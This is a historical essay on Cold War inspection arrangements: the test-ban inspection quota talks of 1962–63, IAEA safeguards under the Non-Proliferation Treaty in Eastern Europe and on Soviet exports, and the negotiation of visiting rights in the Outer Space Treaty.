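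Foster suggested possible sites for ten automatic stations in the United States. Tsarapkin said that three would be enough, in South Carolina, New Mexico and eastern Washington State, and that Soviet scientists had chosen them with earthquake zones in mind. All three areas also contained major American nuclear weapons plants or laboratories. The American minutes record no comment on this, but Washington, like Moscow, had reason to wonder who would service the stations. Under the American paper, couriers would have collected the data every couple of months, so even unmanned stations would have brought foreign visitors.

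Neither side moved on the number of inspections. Foster said that with three inspections a year, the Americans would have to save one until almost the end of the year in case something suspicious happened, which left two. Tsarapkin said the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in eight to ten times a year. At the same meeting, Foster announced that the United States would test underground in Nevada within days, and Fedorenko asked whether the talks were a cover for more testing.

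### Two ideas of an inspection

The American paper proposed that an international official certify which events had been located but not explained. The United States and Britain would choose which certified events on Soviet territory to inspect, and the Soviet Union would choose among those on American and British territory. The host could not object to an inspection until the yearly quota had been used up.

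Under the American proposal of 1961, an American or British leader would head inspections in the Soviet Union. Half the inspectors would be American or British, and half would come from countries tied to neither side. For inspections in the United States, the leader and half the team would be Soviet. The United States was also willing to let an international official choose the inspectors, as long as none came from the host country. The team would search with low-flying aircraft and on foot, and drill if necessary, while host observers watched. Kennedy accepted any reasonable precaution to keep inspectors from spying on the way to the site.

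The area the Americans wanted to search on each inspection depended on how many seismic stations were nearby. In 1961, when they still expected 19 internationally staffed stations on Soviet territory, they had proposed 200 or 500 square kilometres. Because Moscow refused to accept more stations, they could not locate an event as precisely, and they now wanted 700 to 800 square kilometres, roughly a circle 15 kilometres in radius.

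Soviet negotiators never answered this paper in detail. Their earlier remarks had suggested a very different kind of visit. Dean reported that Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, had spoken of "invitational" inspections, but too vaguely to show whether inspectors would have an unquestioned right to come. Khrushchev's December letter implied that inspectors should visit only earthquake regions. Kennedy objected that an unexplained tremor where earthquakes were rare would be the most suspicious.

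Moscow wanted to agree on the number of inspections first and thought the other terms would then be easy to settle. Washington wanted to start with those terms, because the rules on who chose the site could make any number of inspections worthless.

### From seven visits to a treaty without any

On 31 January Fedorenko ended the private talks and moved the subject to the eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. An American briefing note, quoted by the State Department, described this as a tactic to make the other delegations press Washington rather than a sign that Moscow had lost interest in a ban.

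Washington lowered its demand again. On 1 April the United States and Britain formally proposed seven inspections a year and seven automatic stations, according to an official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). A week later the Czechoslovak delegate, Kurka, dismissed the proposal as a way of avoiding the main question. He maintained that the question of how many inspections to hold was "exclusively a political one", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1963).

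The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered in practice. Soviet scientists had claimed that no more than 60 events a year in their country remained unidentified. If five of those were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random but always recognised a test when they reached one, they would find at least one test about 23 per cent of the time with three visits and about 47 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would choose sites better than that, but they might also miss the evidence.

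On 15 April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev. Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), suggested that a quota spread over several years might be more flexible than an annual one, but gave no figure. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report of the time, cited sources who believed the figure was 30 inspections over seven years, which would have lowered the Western demand to just over four a year. On 22 April, two days before the American and British ambassadors delivered the letter, Khrushchev hinted that he might withdraw his offer.

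In July Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham went to Moscow for the final negotiations. Gromyko would not accept inspection, as Realtime 1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban* (1963) recounts, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. On 25 July they initialled a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own instruments. Their governments signed this Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and Moscow then withdrew its offer of two or three inspections a year.

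### Why the offer failed

Soviet officials blamed American bad faith. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who saw Khrushchev in December 1962 on an errand for the Vatican, also talked to an official named Zhukov, whom Khrushchev had told him to see again. Rusk recorded Cousins's account of this conversation in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. According to Zhukov, Khrushchev had been sure that three inspections and three stations would satisfy Washington, and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had said that two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov said Soviet leaders now felt "hoodwinked".

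Dean denied making any such offer. In a letter of February 1963 (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*), he recalled telling Kuznetsov the previous November that Washington wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events, or 12 for 60 events and 20 for 100. Better instruments might now reduce the number to eight or ten. Kuznetsov insisted on two or three, and when Dean refused he said, "then there can be no agreement."

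Dean was defending himself, but he said he had reported the conversation at the time, and another American had been in the room. The Soviet version also changed. In December Khrushchev wrote that Dean had suggested two to four visits, and in February Kuznetsov said three. In a private message of April 1963, Kennedy attributed the dispute to "an honest misunderstanding". That may explain Khrushchev's resentment, but it does not explain why the talks failed, because by April each government knew exactly what the other wanted and they still did not agree.

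American politics limited how far Kennedy could go, since any treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. His December letter mentioned the concern of Congress, though it said inspection mattered for its own sake. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who supported a ban, told the Senate in March that American detection was better than the public knew and that the number of inspections could safely fall. Kurka quoted him at length to show that the Western demands had no scientific basis. But Humphrey was defending a lower number of inspections and did not argue that Washington could do without them.

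Khrushchev had his own critics. In *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John* (1971), Cousins recalled hearing in Moscow that Khrushchev needed agreements with Washington to justify himself after the retreat from Cuba. A test ban in three environments gave him such an agreement without foreign inspectors, so he had less reason to keep his unpopular offer of inspections open.

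Fear of espionage still mattered, but it does not fully explain Moscow's resistance to more inspections. Ten visits of 800 square kilometres each would have covered less than a two-thousandth of Soviet territory in a year, and inspectors could have gone only where a seismic event had occurred. American satellites could already photograph missile sites without permission. Nobody could predict where seismic events would occur, though, and Kennedy admitted that one might happen beside a sensitive defence installation. Moscow had accepted unlimited visits in Antarctica because it knew what inspectors would find there, but even a few visits inside the Soviet Union were harder to accept when it could not choose the places in advance.

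A small quota did not bring agreement because the two governments wanted inspections for different purposes. Khrushchev offered a few as a political concession, while Kennedy needed enough to make cheating risky.

In 1965 the American arms control agency estimated that, because seismology had improved, three inspections a year would do what seven would have done in 1963. Foster asked his colleagues whether to accept two or three if Moscow renewed its offer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that a few visits would make much difference, because inspectors could not visit a test that nobody had detected. The Soviet delegate at the United Nations rejected even technical talks, saying that the obstacles were political.

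## Nuclear safeguards on other states and on Warsaw Pact allies, 1954 to 1975

While Soviet diplomats were refusing inspections for underground nuclear tests, their government came to accept the inspection of other countries' nuclear plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required every member state without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors from the IAEA. The inspectors visited reactors in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, but not in the Soviet Union, because the treaty exempted states that already had nuclear weapons.

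### How safeguards work

A reactor makes plutonium as it burns uranium fuel. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, a few kilograms of which are enough for a bomb. IAEA safeguards are meant to detect whether a government has taken such material out of its civil programme.

The government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports to the Agency how much it has, in what form and where. Inspectors visit the plants, compare the operators' books with the reports, and count, weigh or sample the material. Between visits, their seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a store or moved fuel.

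Reactors are fairly easy to check because fuel arrives in metal assemblies that inspectors can count one by one. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid are harder, and there the inspectors work out a balance:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 280, it should have 520. If inspectors measure 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken them. In a plant that handles 5,000 kilograms a year, a measuring error of 0.2 per cent comes to 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms the Agency assumes are enough for a bomb.

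When the figures do not match, the inspectors ask the government to explain, and the Agency can request a special visit. Its governing board can take an unresolved case to the United Nations Security Council. Nearly all visits, however, are routine inspections of plants the government has declared. A government can also reject an individual inspector, which it cannot do in Antarctica.

### Early suspicion of the Agency

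Moscow had proposed something very similar on 11 June 1947, a year after rejecting the Baruch Plan. Gromyko suggested an international commission whose inspectors would visit mines and atomic plants, including Soviet ones, check their accounts, weigh and analyse the material, and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation, wrote home that the plan was a new Soviet concession, and in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) he sees a great similarity to the later treaty. But the plan accompanied Gromyko's earlier proposal for a ban on atomic weapons, which would have obliged the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, and by May 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

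The IAEA grew out of a speech Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in December 1953, according to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*. He wanted governments to share nuclear material for peaceful purposes through an international agency. In May 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, expressed concern that the plan might increase the supply of material for weapons. The worry was reasonable, since every new power reactor would make plutonium. Potter (1985), in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation*, finds it hard to tell whether Molotov meant it or just wanted to spoil a popular American proposal.

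If he did mean it, the worry had little effect on what Soviet negotiators did next. They joined the talks on the new agency because they saw a chance of political influence and scientific exchange and did not want Washington to dominate civil atomic energy, according to Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016). They supported India and other developing countries in their opposition to safeguards. Even so, American and Soviet negotiators at times got on strikingly well, according to the Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, a note on research by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich.

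The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. According to Quester's *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1972), Moscow consistently opposed its inspections until 1963. The Soviet Union also attached looser conditions to its nuclear exports than the United States did. Most of these exports were small research reactors, but China received more. Quester thinks Soviet aid must have helped China get the bomb sooner, though Moscow probably never intended that. He attributes the aid partly to carelessness and partly to the consequences of refusing an important ally.

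Potter dates the change from a careless to a strict Soviet export policy to 1958. That summer, during a crisis over the Taiwan Strait, Mao Zedong seemed indifferent to nuclear escalation, which sharpened Soviet fears about Chinese weapons.

### From opposition to insistence

Moscow took about four years to change its position on IAEA inspection. In 1965 the Agency unanimously adopted a fuller set of safeguards rules, with Soviet support. But the Soviet government left inspection out of the draft non-proliferation treaty it presented that September. On 3 March 1966 Tsarapkin told the disarmament conference in Geneva that his government was willing to consider IAEA safeguards on states without nuclear weapons. Some non-aligned delegations had asked for this. By November Soviet negotiators were demanding that every state without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear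 work.

Fear of a West German bomb is the best-documented reason. Timerbaev (1999), *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, is an account of the negotiations by one of the Soviet diplomats who conducted them. In September 1966 Igor Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation to the IAEA, told Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, that West Germany was Moscow's main concern. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, also gave fear of a West German bomb as the chief motive in his memoirs. A Politburo-approved foreign policy statement from January 1967 called for an agreement to keep nuclear weapons "in any form" from West Germany and other states without them.

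Fear of Germany does not explain the date, however, because Moscow had been warning of a West German bomb since 1956 and still spent years opposing the inspectors who might have detected one. On Timerbaev's account, industrial countries, above all West Germany, had begun planning large civil nuclear programmes by the mid-1960s, and the Soviet leadership wanted strict international control over them.

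Before its break with China, Moscow had an ally that wanted nuclear help with few questions asked. Once the quarrel was open, Quester argues, the Soviet Union had no communist government to which it might offer nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by supporting a ban. But IAEA inspection could not restrain China, which did not belong to the Agency and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

China may have distracted Khrushchev from Germany for a while. In 1963 he was ready to accept a non-proliferation text that would have permitted a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with multinational crews, according to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*. Polish leader Władysław Gomułka accused him of caring more about stopping China than about keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany. Polish and East German objections blocked the text, and Moscow then insisted on banning any such fleet.

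Better relations with Washington could explain the timing, since the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to IAEA inspection in the year of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They also made a joint text possible, especially after the United States gave up the planned NATO fleet in 1966. But a wish to please Washington cannot explain why Moscow later demanded more inspection than Washington did. Quester describes the Soviet position by the end of 1967 as "more Catholic than the Pope". He suspects some of this zeal was propaganda, because any West German who objected to the inspectors could be accused of wanting a bomb.

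These motives would probably not have been enough if inspectors had also been coming to Soviet plants. In December 1966 Seaborg told Rusk he had a strong impression that Moscow would accept mandatory safeguards if they did not apply inside the Soviet Union and if the treaty did not treat Western Europe's own inspectors as equal to the IAEA's.

### Who would inspect West Germany?

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom in 1957 and inspected their civil plants through its joint staff, partly to keep industrial secrets from foreigners. Francis Perrin, France's senior atomic energy official, shared Moscow's suspicion that foreign inspectors might spy. He told Seaborg in 1964 that he opposed IAEA safeguards because the inspectors might come from "any country, like Russia".

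The American draft treaty of 1965 therefore spoke of IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards. Soviet negotiators called this self-inspection, and some American officials privately agreed. Foster told President Johnson in December 1966 that Euratom's procedures would not satisfy Moscow because they meant American allies inspecting one another. Rusk said on television that other groups of countries might want to form small "families" that inspected themselves. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, called them "Sovatom" and "Arabatom".

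West Germany's negotiator, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, told an interdepartmental meeting in February 1967 that Bonn should try to avoid an article on safeguards. If that failed, he said, the same safeguards should cover civil plants in nuclear and non-nuclear states. He also wanted fewer human inspectors and more automatic instruments at key points in the fuel cycle. In March Foster proposed a compromise under which the IAEA would take over if it and Euratom had not agreed within three years on how to check Euratom's work. Bonn's coalition government rejected it, although the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable.

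Timerbaev suggested the solution during an outing from Geneva in the summer of 1967. He and his Soviet colleague Vladimir Shustov were riding up a mountain above Montreux with two Americans, George Bunn and Culver Gleysteen. He proposed that the treaty require each state to make an agreement with the IAEA, either individually or together with other states. The Euratom countries could then negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors, but the IAEA would still have to satisfy itself that the system worked. Another Soviet delegate had found a precedent in the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, which allowed such group agreements.

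In September the two delegations agreed on a text and sent it home under misleading names. The Soviets presented it to Moscow as the "Foster plan", and the Americans presented it to Washington as the "Roshchin plan", after Alexei Roshchin, the head of the Soviet delegation. The names were meant to make approval easier, but they nearly backfired when the American ambassador discussed the text with Gromyko and each man attributed it to the other side. The ambassador's report puzzled officials in Washington who did not know that Rusk had already allowed Foster to give the IAEA the leading role.

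On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties with Article III, on inspection, left blank. They filled it in on 18 January 1968, after Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor urging him to accept the article. Each non-nuclear state would accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, under an agreement with the IAEA. All parties, including the Soviet Union, would promise not to supply such states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially made for producing it, unless the IAEA could safeguard the material.

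Moscow had wanted the article to mention reactors by name, but gave way because the material inside a reactor would come under safeguards anyway. It did get a much shorter deadline than the three years Western governments had wanted. Talks with the IAEA had to begin within six months of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within another eighteen months.

West Germany did not meet that timetable. It signed the treaty in November 1969 but did not ratify it until May 1975. Euratom and the IAEA reached their agreement in 1973. Fischer (1994), a former senior IAEA official, writes in *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Safeguards in the CIS and East-Central Europe* that the agreement made the two organisations jointly responsible for checking the plants. Timerbaev says that IAEA inspectors did not actually begin work in the Euratom countries until 1978.

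### Why the treaty exempted Soviet plants

The exemption was consistent with the treaty's logic, because safeguards exist to catch a state secretly turning civil material into bombs, and a state that may legally build bombs has no reason to do it secretly. The exemption also suited the Soviet doctrine of matching inspection to disarmament, since only the non-nuclear states were giving up a whole class of weapons.

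Other governments objected that their industries would have to accept inspectors while American, British and Soviet competitors did not. In response, the United States and Britain offered to open civil plants of their own to the IAEA. Moscow scoffed at the offers. Quester agrees that they proved nothing about weapons, but he thinks a Soviet offer would have helped persuade reluctant countries to join. He attributes Moscow's refusal to an aversion to inspection that had survived the arguments of the 1950s. Moscow made its own offer only years later.

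Timerbaev, who helped write Article III and had reason to be proud of it, regards it as a definite step away from the attitudes of 1946, though he acknowledges that it did not bring inspectors onto Soviet territory. The article did bind Moscow to a principle it had often described as espionage, but the inspections it supported applied only to other states.

### How Moscow kept control of its allies

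Morokhov had told Seaborg that if Washington persuaded West Germany to accept IAEA safeguards, Moscow would have to arrange the same for Eastern Europe. Moscow already controlled the part of its allies' nuclear industry that mattered most for weapons, so this was a smaller concession than it sounds.

Nearly all the region's reactors were of Soviet design, and Soviet factories supplied fuel assemblies made to fit them. Most of the allies sent their spent fuel back to the Soviet Union for reprocessing or storage. Fischer described this system in 1994, when the Czechs were already turning to Western suppliers. Romania was the exception and ordered its power reactors from Canada.

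In 1972 Quester expected Moscow to discourage East Germany and its other Warsaw Pact allies from building reprocessing plants, and perhaps to forbid it. Any plutonium from their fuel would stay in Soviet stores until civil reactors could use it, even if it officially belonged to the ally. Quester also expected Moscow to keep its allies from building nuclear-powered warships. That would close a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans nuclear explosives but lets a state withdraw fuel from safeguards to run naval reactors.

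An allied government that wanted a bomb would have had plutonium only in highly radioactive spent fuel, and no reprocessing plant to separate it. The arrangement also made inspection simple, because inspectors mostly had to count fuel assemblies at reactors. The plants where material is hardest to account for were in the Soviet Union, outside safeguards. IAEA inspection of Eastern Europe showed the West what it could already have guessed, that Moscow was not letting its allies build bombs.

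Under safeguards, international officials could now visit nuclear plants in the Warsaw Pact allies, whose governments were sensitive about outsiders. The visits also brought foreigners close to Soviet-designed reactors, though these held few military secrets.

### Romania's objections

Romania resisted most strongly inside the Warsaw Pact. Albania, which sided with China, refused to sign. Soviet minutes published by the Wilson Center record two rounds of argument between the Romanian leaders, Nicolae Ceaușescu and Ion Gheorghe Maurer, and the Soviet party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and premier, Alexei Kosygin.

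When Ceaușescu and Brezhnev met in Moscow in March 1967, the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty's article on inspection was still blank. Ceaușescu called this a "blank check" that would let the Americans meddle in other countries' peaceful nuclear work. He also wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none, and to take real steps towards disarmament. Brezhnev replied that the Soviet nuclear shield already protected Romania and that the treaty was "mainly directed against" West Germany and the NATO countries. He was trying to win over a sceptical ally, but the same reason for the treaty appears in the Politburo's own papers.

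When the Soviets warned that nuclear weapons would spread without a treaty, Maurer answered more bluntly that at least Romania's hands would not be tied. Brezhnev asked whether this meant that Romania intended to build a bomb. Maurer had already said that it did not, mainly because it could not, and that it might have seen the matter differently if it could. Romania also had a practical grievance over Moscow's reluctance to share its nuclear technology, and was looking to the United States instead.

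By the next meeting, in Sofia in March 1968, the text of Article III was ready. Ceaușescu now wanted safeguards to apply only to activities connected with the production of nuclear weapons. Taken literally, this would have kept inspectors out of most civil plants, which Article III was meant to cover. Brezhnev and Kosygin would not reopen the text. Ceaușescu also asked the Warsaw Pact to declare that nobody would sign the treaty until American aggression in Vietnam had ended, but Brezhnev told him the other members would not agree.

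Romania nevertheless signed on the first day, in July 1968, along with the Soviet Union's other East European allies except Albania. Quester infers that Moscow had warned Bucharest to show its independence on a less sensitive subject. He had no documents to prove it, but the minutes show how much effort Brezhnev had already put into persuasion.

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on both sides, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970. States that had joined by then had until March 1972 to bring safeguards agreements into force. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary did so in February and March 1972, and Poland and Romania followed in October. The agreements were based on a model that the IAEA had completed in 1971, and they opened all of each country's peaceful nuclear material to inspection. In 1972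 this material was mostly at research reactors, though East Germany already had a small power station at Rheinsberg.

The Warsaw Pact allies accepted inspectors several years before the Euratom countries did. Morokhov had spoken as if Eastern Europe would open its plants in return for West Germany doing the same, but Moscow did not make its allies wait.

### Conditions on Soviet exports

Moscow had less control outside the alliance and came to rely more on conditions of sale. Soviet officials told American officials that they generally required buyers to return spent fuel. They were vaguer about particular customers, and by the mid-1980s had still not confirmed that the rule would apply to Cuba. The Soviet Union also joined the group of supplier countries that met in London from 1975 to agree on common rules for nuclear exports.

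Cuba had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Soviet Union was a party and could not supply Cuba with reactors unless the IAEA inspected the material in them. In 1980 Cuba made safeguards agreements with the IAEA for a Soviet power plant and a research reactor. Castro, who had turned away foreign inspectors after the missile crisis, had to accept them to get nuclear electricity.

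India, which had not signed the treaty either, was a harder test. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. Moscow reacted mildly, as Washington did at first. India then needed about 230 tons of heavy water, which some reactors use to slow down neutrons, for the second unit of its power station in Rajasthan. According to the most detailed account Potter found, the Soviet Union agreed in September 1976 to sell it 200 tons in instalments and delivered 55 tons that year.

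The United States and Canada intervened to get stricter safeguards on the sale, though accounts differ on whether they did so before or after the first delivery. They wanted safeguards to follow the heavy water, and anything produced with it, into every plant that used it, and to remain on the power station permanently, even after the original water had gone. One American who took part told Potter that neither the Soviet Foreign Ministry nor the Soviet atomic energy committee had at first noticed how India might get round the safeguards.

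Moscow concluded contracts for the remaining 145 tons of heavy water only after India signed an agreement with the IAEA on 17 November 1977. But under the agreement, safeguards would begin only when the Soviet water entered the station's heavy-water system, and India hoped to produce enough of its own. Potter suggests that India may have bought the Soviet water mainly as insurance, intending not to use it and so to avoid the inspections.

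Even at their strictest, the terms covered only one power station and the nuclear material it produced, and India could keep inspectors out of its other plants. In the London talks, Moscow had endorsed selling only to countries that opened all their nuclear plants to inspection, but it would not apply the rule unless other suppliers did. The suppliers did not adopt it together until 1992 and 1993.

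## The Moon and the seabed: inspection of places not yet armed, 1966 to 1971

Safeguards inspectors visited other countries' nuclear plants but not Soviet ones. Two treaties that Moscow negotiated in the same years were formally more equal, because they let other governments check Soviet activities too. But they applied to the Moon and the ocean floor, where nobody had yet put a nuclear weapon.

### Two drafts for the Moon

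On 7 May 1966 President Johnson called for a treaty that would keep the Moon peaceful and let the astronauts of every country explore it. Gromyko asked the United Nations on 30 May to take up a treaty on much the same principles, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. A committee of lawyers from 28 countries began work on them in Geneva on 12 July. Most delegates wanted rules in place before the Americans or the Soviets landed people on the Moon.

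In *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons (1967) compare the American and Soviet drafts and find few differences of substance, one of which concerned visits. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies. Its sixth article would have opened all areas there, and every station, installation, vehicle and piece of equipment, "at all times" to other states active there. American drafters took this from the inspection article of the Antarctic Treaty.

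The Soviet draft covered the whole of outer space but had no article on visits to stations. It promised free access to all regions of celestial bodies, which would let an astronaut walk up to a foreign base but not go inside. The Soviet delegate said that regions and stations were different matters.

Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, soon agreed that the treaty should cover all of outer space, as the Soviets and many neutral countries wished. In return, Platon Morozov, who led the Soviet delegation, agreed to consider adding American provisions on access to stations and on reporting. The treaty's scope grew, but its article on access still applied only to celestial bodies.

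### "At all times" or by appointment

Morozov accepted the American article on access with three changes. He wanted to remove the opening words about all areas, which another article would cover, and the phrase "at all times". He also wanted visits to be reciprocal and to take place at a time agreed between the two parties. He described these as drafting changes.

Goldberg accepted the first change but rejected the others, saying that they would frustrate the right of access and that the Antarctic rule had caused no difficulties. If both sides must agree on the time of a visit, a host can block it by calling every date inconvenient. On 3 August, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966), Goldberg said that prior agreement implied "a sort of veto". Morozov answered that his government recognised the principle of free access but that the Americans had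 not suggested a practical way to apply it to space vehicles. He would not accept a right to visit unless the text also said how states were to exercise it.

The Soviet delegation argued that the timing of visits should be agreed because a visit at the wrong moment might endanger a crew or interrupt its work. Some of Washington's allies thought this reasonable and looked for wording that would protect crews without giving the host a veto. Japan proposed keeping "at all times" and obliging visitors to take every precaution against disturbing the station. Italy proposed immediate access, as long as the timing did not put lives or equipment at risk. The British delegate, Darwin, agreed that safety was vital but warned that requiring a separate agreement for each visit might defeat the whole principle of open access, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting*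 (1966). The delegate of Mongolia, which sided with Moscow, argued instead that timing should be a matter for agreement because states would keep jurisdiction over the objects they launched.

Access was also linked to a dispute over military equipment. Morozov was willing to let military personnel do peaceful research on the Moon, as in Antarctica, but not to let them bring military equipment, even for science. Goldberg pointed out that the rockets carrying astronauts had come out of military research. He thought free access would settle the matter, because visitors could tell equipment with a peaceful use from something like a rocket with a nuclear warhead.

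### What reciprocity might mean

The delegates spent a good deal of time on the word "reciprocity", partly because the Soviet delegation never adequately defined it. Dembling and Arons record several readings that worried other governments. Under one, a state that did not want to see other countries' stations would not have to open its own. Under another, a state without a station could not visit anyone else's, since it had nothing to show in return. Under a third, a country with one station could see only one of another country's five.

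The first reading would have suited Moscow. The Soviet Union had hardly used its right to inspect in Antarctica, and on the Moon it could have closed its stations to inspection by not visiting American ones.

Goldberg offered a narrower meaning of reciprocity. Each state would have a right to visit, whether or not the other state had ever asked to visit it, and would lose that right only if it had itself refused visitors. He thought international law already implied this and saw no need for the word, but he was prepared to include it if everyone shared his reading and the rest of the article was consistent with it.

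### The American concession and the Soviet demand

When the talks resumed in New York on 12 September, the American delegation presented a new text of the article. It left out "at all times" and included "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors would have to give reasonable advance notice, so that the two sides could consult and take precautions. Four days later, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966), Goldberg explained that he had borrowed from the Japanese and Italian proposals and had tried to meet the main Soviet objections.

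The Press' *Russian Demand On Space Shots* (1966), a New Zealand newspaper report, called this an "abandonment" of American insistence on open access. That was too strong, because the host would receive notice of a visit but its consent would not be required. Goldberg later told the Senate that the requirement to consult gave the host no veto. He also said Washington had changed its mind about copying the Antarctic rule because crews on the Moon would depend on a fragile oxygen supply and travel would be hard. The Americans did not want a Soviet visit to endanger their astronauts. They also thought surprise visits were unnecessary, because forbidden activity on the Moon would be extremely difficult to hide.

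The Soviet delegation did not respond to the new text, but first sought equal access to tracking stations abroad. A government that launches spacecraft needs ground stations around the world to follow them, because the Earth's rotation carries each station out of view of the craft. Morozov counted 23 countries that had agreements with the United States for this purpose. He demanded that any state giving such facilities to one party give them to all parties on equal terms. Otherwise, he said, the United States could use the treaty to keep advantages that it denied to the Soviet Union. He now called equal access the key issue in the treaty.

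Eleven countries objected at once. Goldberg used three imaginary states, A, B and C, to explain the problem. If A let B build a tracking station, the Soviet article would oblige A to do the same for C, whatever B had given A in return. If A had tracking stations but shared them with nobody, it would owe nothing. The article would therefore give a state that refused to cooperate the strongest claim on the states that did. The Soviets added an offer to pay their hosts' expenses, but this did not answer the objection.

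Australia's delegate, Kenneth Bailey, said that a government would also have to settle a station's size, its site and the use of foreign staff, and could do so only in direct talks with the state that wanted the station. Although tracking is different from inspection, the Western delegates were making an argument that Soviet diplomats usually made, that foreigners should not work on a state's territory without its specific consent. Moscow was asking for equal access to other countries while trying to make visits to its own stations conditional.

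The session ended on 16 September without agreement. Over the following weeks the two governments negotiated with each other and with the countries that had American stations. The final text obliges a party only to consider requests for tracking facilities "on a basis of equality". The governments concerned still have to agree on each station, so Dembling and Arons conclude that Moscow essentially accepted the American position. Once the tracking dispute was settled, the Soviet delegation also accepted the American text on visits. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 19 December, and sixty states signed it on 27 January 1967. The American Senate consented to it with no votes against. According to the United Nations office for space affairs (UNOOSA), it entered into force on 10 October 1967.

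### Article XII, phrase by phrase

The first of the two sentences in Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" to visitors. The list covers robots and abandoned hardware as well as crewed bases. Like the Antarctic Treaty, it does not mention documents.

The next words limit it to objects on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

Those objects are open to "representatives of other States Parties". The original American draft limited this right to states that were themselves active on a celestial body. The final text gives it to every party, though those without rockets would still need a way to get there. A state can send anyone as its representative. The article does not call these people observers or their visits inspections, and it has none of the Antarctic rules on appointing them, protecting them from arrest or circulating their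 reports.

The visits take place "on a basis of reciprocity", but the treaty does not define reciprocity. Goldberg's reading therefore depends on what diplomats said in 1966. Dembling and Arons say the delegates apparently shared his reading.

The article's second sentence requires visitors to give "reasonable advance notice of a projected visit", but does not specify how many hours or days are reasonable. The notice is meant to let the two sides consult and take maximum precautions for safety and against interference with the "normal operations" of the place. An uncooperative host could prolong the consultations or claim that its normal operations left no convenient day. Washington regarded such delays as a breach, since the article gives the host no right to refuse.

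The treaty has no article on settling disputes, so nobody has the authority to decide such an argument. The American draft would have sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, and the Soviet draft asked the parties only to consult at once, but neither government pressed its version. The treaty also gives the United Nations no part in arranging visits, so each government would have to send its own people, as in Antarctica. In July Morozov had said that Moscow did not want the Secretary-General to have functions that might look like a role in applying the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1966).

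The duty to report activities was another compromise. The American draft made reports compulsory, while Moscow wanted them voluntary. The parties agreed to inform the Secretary-General, the public and scientists as far as was "feasible and practicable", wording close to that of the Antarctic Treaty. A visitor to a lunar station might therefore know little about it beforehand.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

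Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. Article XII provides for inspection only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so the treaty gives states no right to inspect satellites in orbit.

India noticed the gap and suggested adding outer space to the article on access, assuming that countries would one day build platforms there. Dembling and Arons say that other delegations did not seem to take the idea seriously.

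In 1966 satellites could hardly be inspected in orbit, but they could be inspected before launch. In September 1960 President Eisenhower had proposed to the General Assembly that the United Nations verify every spacecraft launch. This would have brought foreign officials to Soviet launch sites, where the same rockets could carry satellites or warheads. Neither of the 1966 drafts revived his proposal. The ban on weapons in orbit came from a 1963 General Assembly resolution that did not provide for inspection, and both governments were content to make the ban a treaty obligation without adding it.

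India also complained that the treaty reserved only the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, and not the space between them, and Austria agreed. The omission left Moscow and Washington free to use space for military satellites, including the ones that photographed each other's missile sites. They agreed to allow visits to bases on celestial bodies, where none yet existed, and relied on their own instruments to monitor each other's satellites and rockets.

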